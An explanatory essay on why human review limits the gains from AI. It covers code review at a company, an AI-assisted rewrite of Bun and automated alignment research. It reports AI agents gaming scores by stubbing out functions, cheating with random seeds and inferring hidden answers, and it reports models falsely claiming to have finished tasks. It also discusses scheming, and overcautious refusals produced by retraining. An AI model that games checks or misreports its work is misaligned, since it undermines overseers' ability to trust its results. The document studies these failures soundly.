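Programmers can test software much faster than doctors can test drugs. They can run thousands of tests in minutes and undo most bad changes the same day. But a colleague usually reads each change before it goes into the product, which takes time even if an AI wrote the change quickly. Researchers have measured code review in detail, so software is the best example for studying how much of the economic gain from AI remains if humans still have to check its work.

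Developers usually submit a change as a pull request, a bundle of edits that colleagues can comment on, send back or approve. Once it is approved, developers merge it into the main code. They can revert (undo) it if it causes trouble.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers the company's 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI.

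The company's total pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to review, and the company passed much of the reviewing to AI.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a human | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a human who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI | about 19% | about 84% |
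| Merged | 91% | 85% |

On these figures, the number of pull requests that no human reviewed grew roughly ninefold, from 11% of the original volume to 32% of a volume three times as large. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment doubled.

Quality didn't visibly suffer. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps much of the earlier human review had been unnecessary, or the AI reviewers did it just as well. But the revert rate doesn't reflect security holes that nobody has found yet, or code that will be hard to change in two years. He and colleagues claim only that quality didn't drop suddenly.

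They also tried to separate AI's effect from other changes at the company by comparing each developer's output before and after starting to use AI. They adjusted for company-wide trends using colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at April 2026 levels of use. Other methods put the average effect of adoption between about 14% and 42%. Developers chose when to start, so the comparison can't fully rule out other causes. The company also didn't limit spending on AI tools, so most other companies would probably gain less.

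Human review seems to be declining in open-source projects too, although the evidence is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that publish AI code. Humans reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappears when every contributor counts equally, so a few prolific accounts may explain it. For the most heavily automated contributors, the rate fell below 30%, but it was only about 50% before AI agents were in use. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that when people worked with AI on pull requests, open-source projects closed most of them without any explicit review.

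### From code to released software

A merged change must still be released before most people can use it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. Among developers who used every kind of AI tool, including agents that work unsupervised, commits (the small saved changes that make up a pull request) rose by 180%, while releases rose by 30%.

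| What the developer produced | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to stages where people still do the work, such as reviewing pull requests and launching products. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. This number describes how well more of one input makes up for a lack of another, and 0.25 is low. As an illustration, suppose that code *X* and human effort *H* count equally in a single stage. With this elasticity, output is

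(½*X*<sup>−3</sup> + ½*H*<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>.

If both start at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%. An infinite amount of code raises it by only 26%.

The data fit this account but don't show how much of the decline comes from review. The biggest drop, from lines of code to commits, happens before anyone else has to look at the work, and may mean only that AI writes more lines than necessary. Some of the extra code may also not have been worth releasing, and faster review would not make it more useful. New apps became more common in three of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where AI might be saving a lot of money without leading to a public release.

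### The port of Bun

In May 2026 one engineer, Jarred Sumner, used AI to rewrite a program of 535,496 lines in 11 days, far faster than anyone could have read it properly. The program was Bun, a toolkit he created for building and running JavaScript software. He wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which rejects many memory errors before a program runs. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked on the port at once, and the work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025, so he has an interest in the port looking good.

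Sumner mostly evaluated the program's behaviour. Bun already had about 60,000 tests, which make more than a million checks and are written in a language that works with either version. He merged the port once it had passed them all on six platforms. He relied heavily on AI critics to review the code itself. Two other copies of Claude looked for faults in each change without seeing the reasoning behind it. Sumner checked that these reviewers were catching real discrepancies and read a lot of the new code beside the old, but the port added more than a million lines.

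The process needed supervision. When Sumner asked for code that would compile, Claude put empty stand-ins in place of some functions that wouldn't. Sumner stopped this simple form of reward hacking by changing the instructions. According to Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*, critics complained that some tests had been altered so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner says no tests were skipped or deleted, which doesn't settle whether any were changed.

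By July, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the port had introduced, all since fixed. In one, a single line both checked a condition and added a file to a list. Zig always ran this line, but Rust leaves the almost identical line out of the version that users install. The file was therefore never added to the list, and live updating of web pages failed in some projects, although it worked in the developers' own version. In another, a temporary value left in the code cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, too few for some real projects.

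Other problems concerned the code rather than its behaviour. The website Random Chaos describes a bug report showing that the port could read memory it had already released, in code that Rust's rules were supposed to make safe. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which an AI wrote, counted 13,365 blocks marked "unsafe", where programmers are responsible for some of the memory safety that the compiler normally enforces. It concluded that most of these blocks could be removed.

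Users could judge the port without reading its code. The software company Prisma ran the same script on both versions. The old version's memory use grew until the system shut it down, while the new version's levelled off at about 118 megabytes. By July the port was running inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and Willison (2026) believed it was on millions of devices.

But the stable release came out only on 20 August (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026, *Bun 1.4*). Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* lists missed release dates from 7 July onwards and counts more than 5,000 pull requests waiting for a decision. If a port by hand would have taken a year, the AI wrote the code about 33 times faster, but users got a stable release only about three times faster. The comparison is rough, because the release also contained many new features and a port by hand would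 have needed time for repairs too.

The port was also unusually easy to evaluate because Sumner had an old version to compare it with and a test suite that had taken years to build. Someone who asks an AI for a new product has no old version or existing test suite to check it against.

### Code that passes its tests

Code that passes automated tests may still not satisfy the people who have to maintain it. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examines this using SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source projects on which automated tests grade an AI's solutions. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers of three of these projects to review 296 AI-written changes as they normally would, without telling them who wrote the changes.

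The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. They would have merged only 68% of these, so reviewers disagreed here as they did on the NeurIPS committees. After adjusting for this, METR found that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, and others broke existing code or failed to solve the problem.

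Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve half of the problems that would take a person about 50 minutes, as judged by tests. The figure fell to about 8 minutes when maintainers judged the solutions instead. METR regards the size of this gap as well established, but found only weak evidence about whether it grows as models improve.

The AI systems got one attempt each and never saw the maintainers' comments, whereas human developers normally revise their work. The systems are also now about a year old or more, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. In an earlier study of 18 larger tasks, METR's own staff reviewed the work, so the two studies' results aren't strictly comparable.

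### The limit on speed-up

A simple formula shows how much review can hold back the gain. Suppose that a fraction *r* of the human work on a change is review, and the rest is production. If AI makes production *s* times faster and review takes as long as before, each change takes *r* + (1 − *r*)/*s* of the original work, so people can complete

1 / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*s*)

times as many changes. As production becomes free, *s* grows without limit and the second term disappears. The gain therefore can't exceed 1/*r*.

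| Review's share of the original work | Gain if production is 10 times faster | Gain if production is free |
|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| *r* = 0.1 | 5.3 | 10 |

Even the smaller gains would be enormous for most industries. But they depend on everyone who used to write code being able to review it, and on reviewers rejecting AI changes no more often than human ones. If reviewers used to accept nearly everything and now accept only half, they must review two changes for each one they merge, which doubles *r* from 0.3 to 0.6 and lowers the limit to 1.7.

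The company can raise the limit by reviewing only a sample of changes. If people read a third of them, *r* falls from 0.3 to 0.1 and the limit rises to 10. But suppose 5% of changes have a serious fault and a reviewer catches 80% of these. When people read everything, 1% of released changes are faulty. When they read a third, about 3.7% are. The company then releases three times as much software but 11 times as many serious faults. It can do better by choosing the sample carefully, for example by reading every change to the payment system and few changes to button colours.

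Automated tests can lower *r* without letting more faults through. Suppose tests catch 80% of the faults before anyone reads the code, maintaining the tests takes 0.02 of the original work per change, and people then read one change in five. Then *r* is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.02 = 0.08, and the limit is 12.5. Only 0.84% of released changes are faulty, fewer than when people read everything without tests. This result holds only if reviewers catch the faults that tests miss as reliably as they catch others. Tests also do little to catch the poor style and ignored conventions that METR's maintainers complained about.

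In Bun's case, Sumner spent 11 days on work that he thinks would have taken three people a year. That is about one hundredth of the human time, not counting time spent after the merge. The tests made this possible, and most of the work of writing them had already been done.

### Verification as the scarce input

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) extends this reasoning to the whole economy. For most of history, growth depended on how much thinking people could do. As AI makes thinking abundant, verification becomes the scarce input, because it still depends on human attention and institutions. AI can carry out work faster than people can reliably verify it, and the paper predicts that this difference, which it calls the Measurability Gap, will widen. Companies may make this worse by giving AI the junior jobs in which future reviewers would have learned to recognise bad work.

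Companies could use AI to verify AI, but the checker may share the producer's blind spots. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 10% of faults. If a second reviewer also missed 10%, independently of the first, the two together would miss 1%. But if 8% of faults are undetectable to every copy of the model, even a hundred copies would miss at least 8%. Neither the copy of Claude that wrote the Bun code nor the copies that reviewed it caught the line that disappeared, although this alone doesn't prove that a different model would have caught it. A mixture of models, tests and people should share fewer blind spots, but would cost more.

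The paper also argues that companies will verify too little because using unverified work is rational for each of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a review costs $100 and that one review in a hundred prevents a fault that would do $50,000 of damage. On average, a review prevents $500 of damage, so it is worth doing. But if customers and strangers suffer nine tenths of the damage, a $100 review saves the company only $50 on average, and the company will skip it even while all its rivals still review.

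### Using work that nobody has checked

People already rely on much work that they haven't checked. Companies build products on open-source code that none of their employees has read, because thousands of others have used it for years without trouble. A supplier that wants to protect its reputation has a reason to check its own work. If the law makes the company in the example pay for all the damage it causes, the $100 review saves it $500, so it will pay for the review even if no regulator looks at the code. Insurance lets a company use unchecked work and survive the occasional failure. The insurer doesn't need to understand the work, since it can set a price from the record of past failures and offer a discount to customers who keep backups.

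This is a good reply to the claim that human reading must limit growth, but it doesn't show that evaluation is unnecessary. An insurer with records of 10,000 similar failures still evaluates the work, using its outcomes. This takes far less effort per change than reading does, so in the formula it is another way of lowering *r*.

These arrangements work best for failures that are common, visible and small enough for the company responsible to pay for. Software makers usually disclaim most liability in their licences, and victims can't sue over a fault they never discover. A good record with one AI model may be little evidence of how its successor will perform, and companies now replace their models every few months. Liability also deters companies less when the damage is very large. A company worth $1 billion can lose no more from causing $100 billion of damage than from causing $1 billion.

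## Alignment research that can be scored

Liability and insurance are weakest against very large damage, such as an AI might cause by pursuing a goal its developers never intended. Alignment research aims to prevent AI from pursuing such goals, and help with this research is the safety benefit people most often seek from AI. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues call automating the research "a leading proposal" for aligning AI systems far more capable than humans in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*.

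One reason is speed, since AI increasingly helps with the research that makes AI more capable. If it did five years of that research in six months, safety researchers working without AI would have six months for work that might need five years. Carlsmith thinks this would probably end in disaster unless making AI safe takes little work. He also argues that an AI able to do alignment research is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligent one. So people who could align a superintelligent system unaided could build the research AI first and get its help, and people who couldn't might still be able to build the research AI.

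### Leike's goal

In 2022 Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed building a "minimal viable product" for alignment, an AI aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable systems. In Carlsmith's version, the AI must safely do all the thinking involved in alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. Leike didn't think the AI had to be smarter than those experts, since it could work faster and try many ideas in parallel. People would only have to recognise good ideas, and could pick the best of 100 or even a million. He thought the main drawback was that a very similar system might speed up AI progress more than alignment.

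OpenAI adopted the goal in 2023. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes a new team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, that planned to build a trustworthy AI that could do alignment research at a human level and use it to solve the rest of the alignment problem, all within four years.

In the online discussion *A minimal viable product for alignment*, one reader of Leike's proposal worried that the AI would find ideas that fool its reviewer, the same worry Christiano's readers had about approval-directed agents. Another replied that this depends on the field, and that honest work becomes easier than deception when reviewers take their time and have well-informed critics. Researchers can avoid this dispute by choosing a problem with known answers, so that nobody has to judge how promising an idea sounds.

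### A weak teacher and a strong student

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment of this kind, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike. They gave AI agents the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak AI model teaches a stronger one. In the main test, the models had to pick the better of two replies to a chat message. The teacher, a small model that did better than chance but made mistakes, labelled the examples, and the student, about eight times as large, learned from those labels. The teacher represents humans who have to supervise AI cleverer than themselves.

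The researchers measured success as performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's best score − teacher's score).

The student's best score is its score after training on correct labels. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the teacher picks the better reply 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels picks it 80% of the time. A student that reaches 64.6% after learning from the teacher has recovered 4.6 points of the 20-point gap, a PGR of 0.23. One that reaches 79.4% has recovered 19.4 points, a PGR of 0.97.

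Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, for a combined total of about 800 hours. They proposed ideas, ran experiments, submitted predictions to a server that returned a PGR, and shared findings and code. Their best method reached 0.97. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent per hour.

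The comparison favours the agents because they used about 800 hours and could start from the researchers' code. Two people working eight-hour days for a week have 112 hours between them. But even if the researchers would have caught up eventually, very few organisations could buy 800 hours of skilled research in five days for $18,000.

The agents did best with a little guidance, while a fixed workflow made them perform worse. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains that each agent got a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using tools that examine a model's internal workings. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas but still reached a PGR almost three times the researchers'.

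The researchers also tried the agents' two best methods on new tasks. The best scored 0.94 at judging mathematical answers and 0.47 at judging code, which was still twice the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse.

### Gaming the score

Some agents raised their scores by reward hacking. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it told the student to choose that answer and ignored the teacher. In coding, one ran the programs to check whether they worked. That is good programming practice, but it defeated the purpose here because people will need weak-to-strong supervision for questions that no such test can answer. Other agents retrained with many random starting values and kept whichever result scored best by chance, or inferred hidden answers from changes in their score.

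Anthropic disqualified the entries in which it detected gaming. The researchers had worked hard to make the tasks difficult to game, but none of them predicted these tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours. Harder questions of the same kind didn't reliably expose the tricks, because some of them worked on those questions too. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing the agents' methods on entirely new datasets.

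### The trial on a production model

The experiment used small open models, so the researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, with the systems Anthropic uses to train its products. The method improved the result by 0.5 points, which could easily have been chance. The Decoder reported in its headline that Claude "beat human researchers on an alignment task" and that the results then "vanished in production".

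That is a fair description of the trial, but the trial was small. Anthropic's announcement calls the method the agents' most effective, whereas the technical report describes it as one that had scored 0.78. The researchers also tried only one simple way of getting the model's opinion of each reply. So the trial shows that a high score on small models doesn't guarantee a useful method, but it gives little evidence about whether the best method would have worked.

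### Ten alignment failures

Weak-to-strong supervision is a stand-in for a future problem, but agents have also worked on faults that AI models have now. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) presented an agent that reduced political bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), among other faults. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) covered ten faults, including deception, sycophancy, invented facts, privacy violations and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training).

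For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to retrain a small open model. They could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model or use any test data. The researchers scored the methods on three to five public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test cases. On each benchmark, they calculated how much of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score a method had closed. If the model scored 0.6 before retraining and 0.9 after, the method had closed 75% of the gap.

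The overall score is the geometric mean of the benchmark results, which is lower when the results are uneven. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 43%, although the ordinary average is 63%. A method that makes no progress on even one benchmark scores zero.

The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault, according to Anthropic. The researchers then ran tests that the agents hadn't been able to optimise for:

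- On a withheld benchmark, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten faults.
- In Petri, a tool in which one AI invents conversations to provoke bad behaviour and another rates the result, the chosen methods did better than the untrained model in almost every comparison.
- The methods still helped on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

Using several benchmarks proved essential. When Chen and colleagues scored a team on a single benchmark for prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in a document or web page, the best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. When tested on two similar benchmarks that the team hadn't optimised for, the method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other.

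Even with several benchmarks, a higher score didn't always mean better behaviour. For two faults, the researchers ran Petri on methods from different parts of the ranking.

| Petri rating, from 1 (safest) to 10 | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Method near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Method at the 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
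| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from reaching the middle of the ranking. Four methods per fault are too few to show whether gains stop beyond that point or only slow down.

The retrained models may also have lost some ability. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged general knowledge, arithmetic or the ability to follow instructions, but their tests could miss a drop of about 11 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Each drop was within the margin of error, but it is unlikely that all ten scores fell by chance. The claim in Anthropic's announcement that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities" is therefore too strong.

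Models can also look safer by refusing more requests. In a larger experiment, agents spent a week fixing ten faults at once in a 32-billion-parameter model. The highest-scoring version got 48 on the study's scale, but the researchers rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. The best version that passed this check got 21.6.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years. The participants had up to eight hours per idea, and their ideas covered seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven after an average of 6.4 hours.

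Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct comparison, because the participants couldn't test and revise their ideas. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the ability checks and scored above zero. A researcher who saw such a result would normally change something and try again.

The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, which favours them even if their ideas are no better. Suppose 150 methods all have a true score of 50, and measurement error typically moves a score by 5 points. The highest measured score will then be about 63. The withheld tests are better evidence because this kind of luck doesn't raise scores on them.

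The comparison also depends on the choice of human figure. On deception, Anthropic's chart shows the agents closing 85% of the gap and people closing 20%, but the 20% is an average over the human proposals. Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. Both relied mainly on training the model to give the same answer under pressure that it gives when asked plainly.

Chen and colleagues prefer to see the result as a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine those methods. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while the study paid its human participants $150 an hour.

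### A weaker model trains a stronger one

The August study also tested something closer to what Leike proposed. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix the ten faults in a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with around 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

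This is more encouraging than the April trial on Sonnet 4. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for Petri, so Petri was no longer a withheld test. Anthropic's normal training must also address many faults besides these ten, and nobody has tested whether the improvement survives further training on other tasks.

### A number, a method or an explanation

In the April experiment, people evaluated the PGR first and then the methods behind it. They needed to check the methods because a high PGR could come from good teaching or from a trick. Wen and colleagues report that understanding and verifying the agents' ideas took far less time than coming up with them would have, as expected from the generation-evaluation gap.

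The August agents produced 1,601 methods, too many for people to rerun, so each agent had to write a short paper before training a model, explaining what it would do and why it should work. The agent couldn't change the paper after seeing the result, and a copy of Claude rejected papers that didn't match the code. A separate search by Claude found cheating in 39 cases (2.4%), mostly agents resubmitting the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Claude's intentions usually show in its written reasoning, but warns that this may not hold for future models.

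The researchers checked each benchmark themselves by reading about 25 examples and 25 model responses. An earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, claimed that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The later version rightly drops this phrase, because fallible humans chose the benchmarks and decided how much harm to a model's abilities was acceptable.

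Nobody had to confirm the agents' explanations to get these scores. A method can work for a different reason from the one its paper gives, just as lithium worked although Cade's theory was wrong. Chen and colleagues investigated why one set of methods worked by rerunning the search for sycophancy fixes under restrictions. When agents could construct any example answers they liked but could only train the model on those examples, the best method closed 4.5% of the gap. Adding one other training technique raised this to 18.7%, compared with 26.4% without restrictions. So most of the gain came from how the agents trained the model, not the data they used.

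Explanations become more useful when a method fails. The method the April researchers tried on Sonnet 4 uses the student's first impressions to correct the teacher's labels. The researchers could see that these impressions were too weak on Anthropic's data to correct much, and they suggested better ways to get them. If they hadn't understood the method, they would have known only that the score had barely moved.

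### Research that people can't follow

The agents' ideas are still understandable, but Anthropic warns that later ones could become much harder to verify, or contain faults that people can't easily catch. It calls this possible outcome an "alien science". Wen and colleagues expect it if developers reward agents only for results.

If a method consistently made models more honest on tests that nobody could game, people would have a reason to use it even if they didn't understand it. But they would find it harder to predict where the method would stop working and to notice when an agent had exploited the test.

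Wen and colleagues suggest training agents to produce work that people can follow. But one participant in the discussion of Leike's proposal cautioned that an AI's thinking may be so unlike ours that it finds it easier to invent a readable line of reasoning than to follow one. Rewarding clear explanations could then produce clear but false ones, unless somebody also tests them with experiments like the ones on sycophancy.

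### Measures as the bottleneck

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from having and testing ideas to designing good measures. The August study gives some support to the first half of this claim. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from human ideas and let agents choose their own direction in another 30, and both groups did about equally well. In April, though, vague starting points from people helped a lot, so human guidance may still be useful for keeping agents from all trying the same thing.

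There is stronger evidence that the choice of measure matters. Agents scored on one benchmark found methods that failed on similar benchmarks, and without a check for refusals they would have delivered a less helpful model. With several benchmarks and withheld tests, they found methods that made models measurably safer, and people could confirm this without inventing the methods. AI limited to work that people can evaluate can therefore already improve safety where people have a score they can trust, but it is harder to establish whether such scores measure alignment itself.

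Many faults have no such score. Some are too rare or too new to have a benchmark, and Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict which faults the next generation of AI will have. Others may appear only when an AI works on a task for days. The agents could try about 150 methods in two days because each took roughly half an hour to train and could be scored quickly. If each test took three days, five agents in parallel would need about three months to try as many. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

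## Alignment research that cannot be scored

Anthropic's agents reduced faults that benchmarks can measure. Anyone deciding whether to release a much more capable AI also needs to know whether it would do serious harm if it had the chance, and nobody can safely find out by giving it the chance. They have to infer the answer from tests, arguments and experiments on weaker models, and they have no score to check their inference against.

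In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, argued that this could end in catastrophe even if no AI sabotages the research.

### How a safety assessment could go wrong

The plan they examine resembles Leike's. Developers use today's AI agents, together with human researchers, to study how to make the next generation safe. They combine the results into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next generation is scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If the estimate is low enough, they deploy the new agents, which then help to assess their own successors. The cumulative risk of a mistake therefore grows with each generation. If each assessment had a 3% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous AI, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten generations would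 be 26%.

Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with alignment research that looks convincing but contains errors nobody has noticed, which leads people to deploy a dangerous AI they believe is safe. If researchers instead found no way to make the next generation of AI safe, they would at least know that they had failed.

They expect such errors because alignment research involves many fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and about which competent experts may disagree. Writing the code for an experiment, by contrast, is a crisp task, because people can check whether the code works. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though few could write down a rule for doing so. The dangerous ones are those on which people tend to make the same mistake, so adding more reviewers doesn't help. For example, nineteenth-century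 physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, though they had no good evidence for it, and gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905.

Alignment researchers face many such tasks because they can't measure alignment directly. They use stand-ins, such as honesty tests, small models deliberately made misaligned, and probes that read a model's internal activity. Somebody then has to judge what a good result on a stand-in implies about a different, more capable AI in an untested situation. Routine work involves similar judgments, since an agent that searches a model for bad behaviour must decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret an ambiguous response. People chose the performance measure in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, but agents may eventually invent such measures themselves. A flaw in one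 would then affect all the research that tried to improve scores on it.

Other sciences also depend on fuzzy judgments, but they correct most of their mistakes by trying again, as physicists did with the aether. This works less well in fields where hypotheses are hard to test, such as psychology. In alignment, deploying a misaligned AI is the trial that would expose a mistaken assessment, and by then it may be too late to try again.

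### Why AI's errors may be harder to find

Human researchers make mistakes in alignment research too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect AI's mistakes to be harder to find. One is that training on human approval removes the mistakes people notice and leaves the rest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an untrained agent makes 50 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 50 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. They catch 50 errors and miss 50. If training then eliminates the obvious errors, they catch 5 and miss 45. The agent would seem to them ten times more reliable, although the number of errors they miss would have fallen by only a tenth.

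AI may also make mistakes that reviewers don't look for because no human would make them. An agent might put a secret test for scheming in a file called scheming_test.py, which would reveal the test to the model being tested. A reviewer could catch that fairly easily. But AI models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a model might recognise a test written by an AI from wording that looks normal to people.

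Copies of one model that do research will probably share blind spots because they share the same training. They can also produce far more papers than human researchers can, which pressures reviewers to hurry and makes it harder to trace how the papers depend on each other.

A method for aligning an AI far more capable than humans may rely on arguments that humans can't follow. If overseers reject the method, they at least know that the problem remains unsolved. The danger is greater if they approve it anyway, or wrongly believe that they have understood the arguments.

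These reasons are plausible, but there is little direct evidence for them yet. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which developers gave models impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and 29% of the time GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished. Those failures were easy to detect because nobody could have finished the tasks honestly. Research done by AI is also easier to review in some ways, since a reviewer can read an agent's complete log or run the same agent again, which isn't possible with a human colleague.

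### Ten reassuring studies

An assessment can be badly wrong even if every study in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with evidence that a new AI isn't scheming. How reassuring the papers are together depends on whether they could all be wrong for the same reason.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that researchers initially think there is a 20% chance that the AI is scheming. All ten studies then give reassuring results, each twice as likely from a safe AI as from a scheming one. If the studies are independent, each one halves the odds of scheming, so together they divide the odds by 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024. The odds of scheming fall from 1:4 to 1:4,096, a probability of about 0.02%.

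Now suppose that all ten studies rely on an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false. The paper's example is the "persona selection model", roughly the theory that training picks out one of the many characters a language model has learned to imitate. If the assumption is false, a scheming AI passes every study as easily as a safe one does. Relative to a safe AI, its chance of passing all ten is then

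0.9 × 1/1,024 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.101.

The ten studies therefore divide the odds of scheming by about 10 instead of 1,024. This leaves the probability at about 2.5%, a hundred times higher than dividing by 1,024 would.

| Evidence | Probability that the AI is scheming |
|---|---|
| No studies | 20% |
| Ten independent studies | 0.02% |
| Ten studies that share the doubtful assumption | 2.5% |
| A hundred studies that share it | 2.4% |
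| Ten studies that share it and four that don't need it | 0.16% |

Ninety more studies of the same kind achieve almost nothing because they can't reduce the 10% chance that the assumption is false, but four studies of a different kind help a great deal. AI agents will find the ninety similar studies much easier to produce, and those studies will impress readers who judge progress by the number of papers.

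The example is also simpler than real research because it states the shared assumption. Some dependencies don't show up when papers are compared two at a time. If you toss two fair coins and record each result and whether they match, knowing one of these three facts doesn't help you guess either of the others, but knowing any two gives you the third. Dependencies can also appear suddenly. If a new AI learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled this out fails at once.

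One remedy is to have an agent choose a few key papers to reduce the dependencies to consider, but people must then trust the agent's choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent run a few new studies that summarise the findings of a large body of research. Researchers could score the new studies by how well a separate agent, given only those studies, predicts the conclusions of the original research. People could read the new studies carefully, but the studies might still contain an assumption behind the whole body of research.

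### Carlsmith's more hopeful case

Carlsmith also thinks evaluation is a serious obstacle, but he expects people to overcome much of it in stages. He sorts research by how people evaluate it. For some work, they only need to see whether a number has improved, as in Anthropic's scored experiments. For what he calls normal science, they ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether a hypothesis fits the data and what it predicts. For conceptual research, they can only think and argue. His examples are philosophy, predictions about the distant future and some political debates.

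Whether research counts as conceptual, in Carlsmith's sense, depends on how people can check it, not on how deep it is. Relativity was a major conceptual advance, but it doesn't count because physicists could test its predictions. He thinks much alignment research is normal science, and unusually convenient to do. Researchers can examine everything inside a model and repeat experiments at computer speed, while neuroscientists have only limited access to a living brain. The conceptual part of alignment research includes identifying new dangers, devising strategies that nobody can test yet, and arguing that a system is safe.

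Once agents have automated the empirical research, as Carlsmith plans, they could run large numbers of experiments on how well people evaluate conceptual research with AI's help:

- Researchers withhold recent results in string theory from an AI's training data. Physicists who don't know string theory then try to use the AI to reproduce the results.
- Researchers plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether people who missed them can find them with an AI critic.
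- Researchers train an AI on data up to a certain date, and people use it to forecast events that have already happened.
- Researchers train a model on easy problems and check whether it also behaves well on harder ones that they can still mark. This gives them some evidence about problems too hard to mark.

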